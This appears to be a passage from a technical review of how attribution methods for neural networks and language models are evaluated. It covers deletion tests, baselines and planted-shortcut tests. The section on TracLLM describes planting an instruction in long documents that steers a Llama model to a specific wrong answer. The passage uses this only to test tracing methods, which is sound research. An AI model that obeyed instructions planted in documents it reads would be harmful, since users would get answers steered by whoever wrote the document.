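The circularity is easiest to see in a linear model, because nobody disputes how it works. Let the score be $2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient × input gives 2 and 3, so it ranks $x_2$ first.

If the deletion test replaces inputs with zero, removing $x_2$ first gives scores of 2 and 0, while removing $x_1$ first gives 3 and 0, so gradient × input wins. If the test instead lowers each input by 0.5, changing $x_1$ first gives 4 and 3.5, while changing $x_2$ first gives 4.5 and 3.5, so the plain gradient wins. In both cases, the winning method ranks the inputs by how much the test's change to each one lowers the score. In general, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers a linear model's score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the input's weight, so the best order starts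 with the input that causes the largest drop and ends with the one that causes the smallest.

Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a zero baseline favours gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method that averages the score over random masks. They also claim that adding random noise between 0 and 1 favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but this second proof has a sign error. The noise raises each input by 0.5 on average, so disturbing the inputs with the largest weights first raises the score fastest, the worst possible result in a deletion test. The plain gradient would do best if the noise lowered the inputs. Their broader point still holds, because the best order for disturbing inputs depends on what replaces them.

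Picard and colleagues then tested more than a dozen attribution methods on ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, using 11 baselines. These included noise, single colours, shuffled patches and images that kept only some of the original frequencies. The ranking of methods in the deletion test changed considerably with the baseline, and the same happened with a second type of network.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the baseline, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution for the network. The test may therefore favor whichever method most quickly produces images that resemble the training data, regardless of the baseline. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

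Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not solve the problem either. Blücher and colleagues proposed this combination because it gave stable rankings in their experiments. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were also unstable when they included baselines that removed more information.

### Zero embeddings and padding tokens

Results on text look more encouraging at first. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 story passages and 1,000 translations to test six methods, including random scores, on six language models. They removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. They ran the experiment twice, replacing the removed tokens once with zero embeddings and once with padding tokens.

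On the four LLaMA and Qwen models, the order of the methods stayed the same apart from near ties. On the two Gemma-3 models, it did not. Here are two of the 12 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories: zeros | Padding | Gemma-3 4B, translation: zeros | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
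| Gradient × input | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

On Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients fell from first place to joint last among the real methods, while Temperature Scope rose from last to first. The differences between methods also shrank, and on the smaller Gemma model padding almost eliminated them. On the stories, that model's scores were 0.80 or 0.81 for all five real methods, compared with 0.63 for random removal.

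Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result, that their three Scopes outperform older methods, holds regardless of the replacement. The LLaMA and Qwen results support this. But the experiment compared only two replacements, both of which replace a token with a fixed list of numbers, and all five real methods use gradients. Picard and colleagues varied both the replacements and the methods much more, so the two studies do not really contradict each other.

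Semantic Scope measures how sensitive the target token's logit is to each input token. Fisher Scope measures each input token's effect on the whole list of predicted probabilities, and Temperature Scope measures its effect on the model's confidence. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope usually matched or beat methods that use the target, so a method can do well on the deletion test without using it.

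Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on most. Alternatively, the test may not separate specific evidence for a word from general support for the sentence, because removing a fifth of the tokens can make any particular next word less likely by damaging the context. A method can therefore score well on this test without explaining why the model chose one word rather than another.

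### Rewriting the text instead of damaging it

A deletion test could avoid damaged text by replacing the important words with fluent ones. Picard and colleagues object to this approach for images. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. A deletion test would remove the snow first, but an image generator would fill the gap with more snow, restoring the evidence the test had removed.

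Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a generator with a different aim. Their editor is a language model that they trained to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. The test works as follows:

1. A classifier labels a text, and an attribution method ranks its tokens.
2. The test masks the top 10% of the tokens.
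3. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the classifier's second-choice label.
4. If the classifier does not change its answer, the test masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

A method scores well if the editor needs to change few tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use contrastive versions of all the attribution methods because they are asking why the classifier chose one label rather than another.

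They first checked whether the rewritten texts were ordinary enough for the classifier, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original texts. For a general-purpose version of the model reading film reviews, the rates were:

| Replacement | Out-of-distribution texts |
|---|---|
| Three different editors | 0.7% to 10.9% |
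| Deletion | 20% to 84% |
| Blocked attention | 63% to 81% |
| Mask token | 93% to 99.5% |
| Unknown token | 97% to 100% |

The ranges cover six attribution methods, which chose different words to replace. For a version fine-tuned on film reviews, the rates were below 4% with every replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text. Fine-tuning may also make the model worse at detecting unnatural text, so the low rates do not prove that masks are harmless for this version.

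The replacement also affected how the attribution methods ranked. With the general-purpose model, the three editors produced similar rankings, while those from the other replacements often differed. With the fine-tuned model, the rankings were largely similar across all the replacements.

The table below shows the average percentage of tokens masked across all three editors, with each failure recorded as 50%. Lower is better.

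| Method | Fine-tuned, film reviews | General-purpose, film reviews | General-purpose, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.7 | 42.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Random | 45.0 | 44.6 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, two simple methods clearly beat random scores, but KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did not. On the general-purpose model, no method consistently beat random scores for news topics. Most attempts to change its answer on that task failed, so most of the values in that average are 50.

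The poor results for KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients may come from how the experiment used them. Integrated Gradients took only five steps along its path, far fewer than it usually needs. For both methods, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also scaled the two labels' lists of word scores to the same overall magnitude before subtracting them. Suppose two words score 10 and 5 for the chosen label, and 1 and 0.5 for the alternative. The contrastive scores should be 9 and 4.5, but after scaling, the two lists are identical and both differences are zero. The experiment did not rescale the scores of the methods that performed best.

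Even with better settings, the test measures where an editor can most easily change the classifier's answer. In "The film was truly good", an editor can replace "truly" with "not" and turn praise into criticism. "Truly" would then look important, although the classifier might have given the same answer without it. The agreement among the three editors doesn't remove this problem, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three for the same goal.

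### Removing words and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test uses an attribution method to rank the features in every training and test example, removes the top-ranked ones, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has trained on inputs with gaps, a drop in its accuracy is less likely to be caused by unfamiliar text.

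But because ROAR retrains the model, it tests whether the removed words carried information that the rest of the data lacks, not whether the original model used them. Suppose a model relies only on "superb", while "wonderful" occurs in all the same reviews. An explanation that picks out "superb" is right about that model. After ROAR removes "superb", the retrained model can learn from "wonderful" and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test.

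The gaps can also reveal the label. For example, if an attribution method tends to remove words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, the retrained model can learn to predict the label from the position of the gaps. Its accuracy would then stay high even if every useful word had been removed. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since each combination of attribution method and amount of removal needs its own model.

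### Soft perturbation and the amount of text that remains

Ordinary deletion tests use only the order in which the scores rank the tokens. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, wanted a test that also accounts for the size of the scores. Their soft perturbation scales each token's score $s_i$ to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps the token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. A token with a scaled score of 0.9 is therefore kept 90% of the time.

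They measure the effect with the Hellinger distance between the old and new probabilities for the next token, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, and $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance after soft perturbation. For $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$, the test keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$ instead. Then

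$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher values are better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. But Huang and Chan noticed that a method can raise its results just by giving every token a higher score, because the sufficiency test then keeps more of the text and the comprehensiveness test removes more.

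Their remedy raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, if one method's scores are the squares of another's, the two methods rank the tokens identically, but the original test would give them different results. The adjusted test gives them the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples for each, and use the area under the resulting curve.

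The change matters a great deal. These are the sufficiency results on film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original result | Result with equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
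| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The two columns of results use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared. Random scores fell from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. Random scores had done well on the original test largely because they kept ten times as many words as Value Zeroing. This is strong evidence that the older measure was unfair, and it casts some doubt on results that rely on it, including Zhao and Shan's favourable results for ReAGent.

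In the new test, ReAGent's average sufficiency was the lowest of the eight real methods on both smaller models. But Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds to save time, compared with averages of more than 100 in the original experiments, so this was not a fair test of ReAGent.

The new measure does not settle which method is best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models in the study, but several details weaken this result:

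- Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM should use by trying up to five settings for each dataset and model and keeping the one that did best on the same measure. Most of the other methods ran with their default settings.
- On the smaller Llama model, Grad-ELLM's lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Without it, Value Zeroing and attention would come first and Grad-ELLM fourth.
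- When Huang and Chan kept the original attention pattern fixed while removing tokens, Grad-ELLM dropped from first place to seventh of nine on the same model.

Random scores are an even bigger problem for the comprehensiveness measure. On each of the three models, they had a better average than two or three of the real methods. Those methods beat random scores on average sufficiency, so they are probably not worse than guessing, and the comprehensiveness measure probably still depends on something other than explanation quality. Part of the reason may be that a random selection spreads zero embeddings throughout the text.

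Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on three classification tasks. They recorded how often the model's answer changed, and the winner depended on both the test and the model:

| Test | Best on Llama | Best on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Value Zeroing | Attention |
| Insertion | DeepLIFT | Plain gradient |
| Soft comprehensiveness, equal retention | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |

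### What a passed test shows

Nguyen's Integrated Gradients scores for a mixture-of-experts model often failed to add up to the correct total, but they still beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test.

A method can do well on these tests even if its scores add up to the wrong total, because the tests depend only on the order of the tokens. Multiplying every score by ten would make the total wrong but leave the deletion curve unchanged. The 91% offers some reassurance to someone deciding which tokens to examine first, but it doesn't support a claim that a document contributed 40% of the score, because the test doesn't measure the sizes of the scores. Beating a random order is also weak evidence, since a method can do it by finding only some of the important tokens.

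If method A beats method B on a deletion test, the result supports a claim such as "Replacing the 10% of tokens that method A ranks highest with zero embeddings lowers the log-probability of this answer more than replacing method B's top 10%." Because this claim covers only one intervention and one score, it may not hold for masks, for a different share of the text or for the difference between two possible answers. It also does not show how the model works internally.

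Deletion tests are enough for some purposes. If a company wants to know which paragraphs it can cut from a prompt without changing the answers, it can cut the lowest-ranked ones and check the answers, because the test makes the same change the company plans to make. But if someone wants to know whether a model noticed the word "not", a drop in the score after several words are replaced with zeros is only indirect evidence. A single well-chosen edit to the sentence may give better evidence.

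## Which methods find the answer when it is known in advance?

Deletion tests are indirect because nobody knows which words the model used. Known-answer tests avoid this problem. Researchers build or train a model so that they know which tokens it has to use, run several attribution methods on it, and count how often each method ranks those tokens first. For example, they could add a made-up word to some film reviews and label all of those reviews positive, regardless of their other content. If the trained model follows this rule, a faithful explanation should rank the made-up word first.

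Planting a rule does not guarantee that the model learned it. The planted answer counts as the truth about the model only if three things hold:

- The model follows the rule on new examples almost without exception.
- Nothing else in those examples gives away the answer, so a model that never saw the rule can only guess.
- No other token can do the planted token's job. If the made-up word appears twice, removing one copy may change nothing, and leave-one-out would correctly give it a score of zero.

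### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They used made-up tokens such as #0 and #1 in three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also present.
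- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

Real classifiers learn similar rules. The paper cites earlier findings that BERT models largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

To plant a shortcut, the researchers copied random texts from a dataset, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions, and labeled the copies according to the shortcut's rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not reliably predict the label. They then trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

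On new texts that all contained a shortcut, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the remaining words did not indicate the label.

If a favourable review also contains the shortcut token for "positive", the model has two reasons for its answer, and the token may not be the more important one. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

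They measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted one top token for the single-token shortcut and two for the others. Averaging their published results over the three datasets gives:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
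| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(Integrated Gradients has the baseline that worked best for each model, masks for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered texts per explanation.)

Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but the worst method on the LSTM. Gradient × input was the worst on BERT, but it found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM. Even on the same model, a method could do well on an easy shortcut and poorly on a harder one. On the longer film reviews, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM's single-token shortcut but only 0.35 for the token in context.

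A precision near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that a method finds one token and misses the other. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader who ranked tokens by the length of the LSTM's gradients would have to go down 26 places on average to find both tokens of the token-in-context shortcut.

Small changes in settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging a token's slopes lets positive and negative ones cancel, and on BERT this cut the gradient's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the average, found planted tokens in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the average precision over all nine combinations was 0.65 with masks as the baseline, 0.44 with zeros and 0.36 with padding.

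Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so a difference as small as 0.86 versus 0.87 is not meaningful. The experiment did not include leave-one-out or Shapley values.

### Rules in artificial languages

A shortcut is a list of tokens, but a rule of grammar connects tokens to one another. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested whether methods that score pairs of tokens can find such connections. They trained small LSTMs to tell valid strings from slightly corrupted ones in three artificial languages:

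- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols must be the same, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not.
- **Brackets:** round and square brackets must nest correctly, as in "([])".
- **Palindromes:** the second half mirrors the first, with capital letters in the second half, as in "abBA".

The models reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a model can only do this by relying on the grammatical rules. A faithful method should therefore find the strongest interaction between the symbols that a rule connects, such as an opening bracket and its partner.

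Their measure is the average relative rank. For a symbol $i$ with partner $j$ in a string of $N$ symbols, let $R_{ij}$ be the partner's place among all of $i$'s interactions, from 0 for the weakest to $N-1$ for the strongest. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of connected pairs, then

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}} \frac{R_{ij}}{N-1}$$

A score of 1 means that the right partner always came first, and random scores give about 0.5.

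The methods look for joint effects in different ways. Group ablation replaces two symbols together, while Archipelago keeps two and replaces the rest. The Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect over different contexts, and the Shapley–Taylor index is a variant of it. The Hessian measures how the slope for one symbol changes with another symbol, and Integrated Hessians adds up such changes along a path from a baseline. Here are the results for the identity rule:

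| Method | No baseline | Zeros | Valid strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | – | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | – | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | – | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Hessian | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Hessian × input | 0.66 | – | – | – |

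Valid strings make a good baseline because the rule still determines the model's output after symbols are replaced. Suppose the input is "aab", the baseline is "bbc", and the model outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. Replacing either of the first two symbols alone breaks the rule, but replacing both gives "bbb", which is valid. The interaction between these two symbols is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For the first and third symbols, it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. A zero embedding is not a symbol of the language, so the rule does not determine how the model responds to it.

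For brackets, the researchers tried more replacements:

| Replacement | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor | Integrated Hessians | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| The other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Valid strings | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
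| Random, by overall frequency | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Random, by frequency at that position | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Random, missing symbols drawn together | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Random, drawn to fit the remaining symbols | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | – |

The Hessian scored 0.41 and Hessian × input scored 0.54. The best replacement turns "([])" into "[()]", changing every symbol while keeping the structure, but ordinary words have no such counterparts.

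The last row uses the conditional rule, which did slightly better here than the marginal rule in the row above. On palindromes, however, all three methods scored perfectly under the marginal rule, while group ablation scored 0.94 under the conditional rule. The experiment therefore does not settle which rule to use.

Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each had a perfect score on the identity rule with one of the baselines, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail is too strong. But neither scored above 0.84 on brackets or palindromes.

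A model could also reach 100% accuracy on the bracket test just by counting, without learning which brackets belong together. A valid string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". The researchers corrupted strings by changing one bracket, which always makes one of these pairs of counts unequal.

The perfect scores suggest that the model did more than count, because a counting model would treat every ")" as an equally good partner for a given "(". But this reasoning uses the attribution methods to show what the model learned, which the test was supposed to establish independently. It would be better to test the model on strings such as "([)]", which have the right counts but the wrong nesting. The identity rule has no such shortcut.

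### Planted passages in language models

For models that write text, researchers can plant whole passages. *TracLLM* did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and documents of about 11,000 words. The researchers inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places, divided the document into passages of 100 words, and checked which passages each method blamed for the wrong answer:

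| Method | Precision | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage added alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley values from five random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Asking the model to cite passages | 0.22 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.06 | 9 |

If the model gives the planted answer, it almost certainly used at least one of the planted passages, because it would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer without them. But the test does not meet the third condition, since any one copy of the instruction may be enough to produce that answer. The test therefore counts the low scores from leave-one-out as mistakes even though they are correct.

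The repeated instruction also favours adding each passage alone, a method that could miss passages that produce an answer only in combination.

Planting a passage that contains a true fact creates another problem, because the model may have already learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that the four attribution methods it tested could not distinguish between information a model took from its context and information it had learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) likewise found that removing the sentences selected by attribution had a limited effect, since models can write plausible text from memory.

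This weakens the test by Pramanik and colleagues, who joined a story passage to a science passage that answered a question. One of their questions is where photosynthesis mainly takes place in a plant, which many models could answer without any passage. The story always came first, so a method that simply favours later tokens would also do well.

The reported scores do not make sense either. Pramanik and colleagues subtract the story's share of the attribution from the science passage's share. Their own method, HETA, never gives negative scores, and the shares add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, yet they report 5.10 for a Llama model. I would not use these figures to rank methods.

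*RIFT* (2026), a study of how influence travels between tokens, uses invented records such as "river: M", so the model has to look up the letter for a given word and cannot answer from memory. A model qualified for a task if it answered at least 80% of 20 trial prompts correctly, a much weaker check than that of Bastings and colleagues. But the researchers also replaced individual tokens with others of the same kind and measured how much the answer's lead over an unused letter changed. This bases the standard on the model's actual behaviour, but it is a form of leave-one-out, so it has the same circularity as a deletion test with a single removal.

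*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) planted a change in sentiment between two nearly identical sentences and applied attribution to features inside GPT-2 Small rather than to input tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.79 at locating the effect of an inserted sentiment signal but only 0.52 when the signal had been deleted. The methods also agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects, which is further evidence that agreement is a poor sign of faithfulness.

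### Models compiled from known programs

Researchers can avoid the uncertainties of training by writing the model themselves. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program, such as one for sorting a list, into transformer weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested its method on four such models and identified the right attention components perfectly in all of them. The result shows that the method can find the working parts of a very simple model, but the experiment did not test scores for input tokens. A newer collection offers 86 programs with compiled models that its creators consider more realistic, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

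Even when the program is fully known, there isn't one correct score per token. One of the four programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are of a certain kind. If the tokens are x, x, x and y, the fraction of x is 0.75. Deleting y raises it to 1, so y gets a score of −0.25. Replacing y with z leaves the fraction at 0.75, so y gets a score of 0. Known-answer tests work best when the question is which tokens matter at all, because the size of a score depends on the baseline.

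### Why human highlights are not a known answer

Many datasets include words that people have marked as important. Using these words as the known answer tests only whether an explanation is plausible, because the model may rely on other words. In reviews with ratings, for example, people might mark words of praise or criticism while the model relies on "3 out of 10".

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) gives a more extreme example. A model trained to answer questions about a text could still give the same answers after the researchers replaced the questions with empty strings. People would consider the question essential, but a faithful explanation of those answers might assign it almost no importance.

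Human highlights also stay the same when the model changes, so they can't be right for both models if two models reach the same label through different words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) compared human highlights with model behaviour on six datasets and found that how well they accounted for predictions varied greatly between models and between labels. Evidence labels from another language model have the same weakness. Pramanik and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which can identify the evidence in a passage but not how the tested model used it.

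### Do the results carry over to ordinary text?

The main objection to known-answer tests is that planted rules are much simpler than natural language. A made-up token always means the same thing, whereas the evidence in a real review may be spread over many words that change one another's meaning. *Tracr* makes a similar point about compiled models and calls success on them "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

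Jumelet and Zuidema used RoBERTa to judge whether English sentences were acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a grammatical analysis. With a baseline of zeros, which had worked poorly for the artificial languages, three of the four methods scored 0.70 to 0.75, among the highest scores in the experiment. The best score was 0.76, for group ablation with padding tokens as the baseline.

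The methods may behave differently on natural text, or RoBERTa may not rely much on these grammatical links. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows which connections RoBERTa uses. It therefore shows only that a ranking of methods from artificial languages may not hold for English, not that zeros are a good baseline there.

Defenders of known-answer tests can reply that a method that fails on simple cases shouldn't be trusted on hard ones. This argument is convincing when the test measures what the user wants to know. Gradient × input missed more than half of the single-token shortcuts in BERT, so there is little reason to trust it to find subtler clues in the same kind of model. The argument is weaker when the test measures something else, as when leave-one-out missed the repeated instruction.

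Success on a simple case does not always generalise. The length of the gradient found nearly all the shortcuts in BERT, but it had the lowest precision of any method on the long documents given to Llama. The two experiments differ in the model, the length of the text and the size of the scored units, so they do not show which difference was responsible. Someone who wants to explain how a chatbot uses long documents would need to run a planted test on that model, with documents of similar length.
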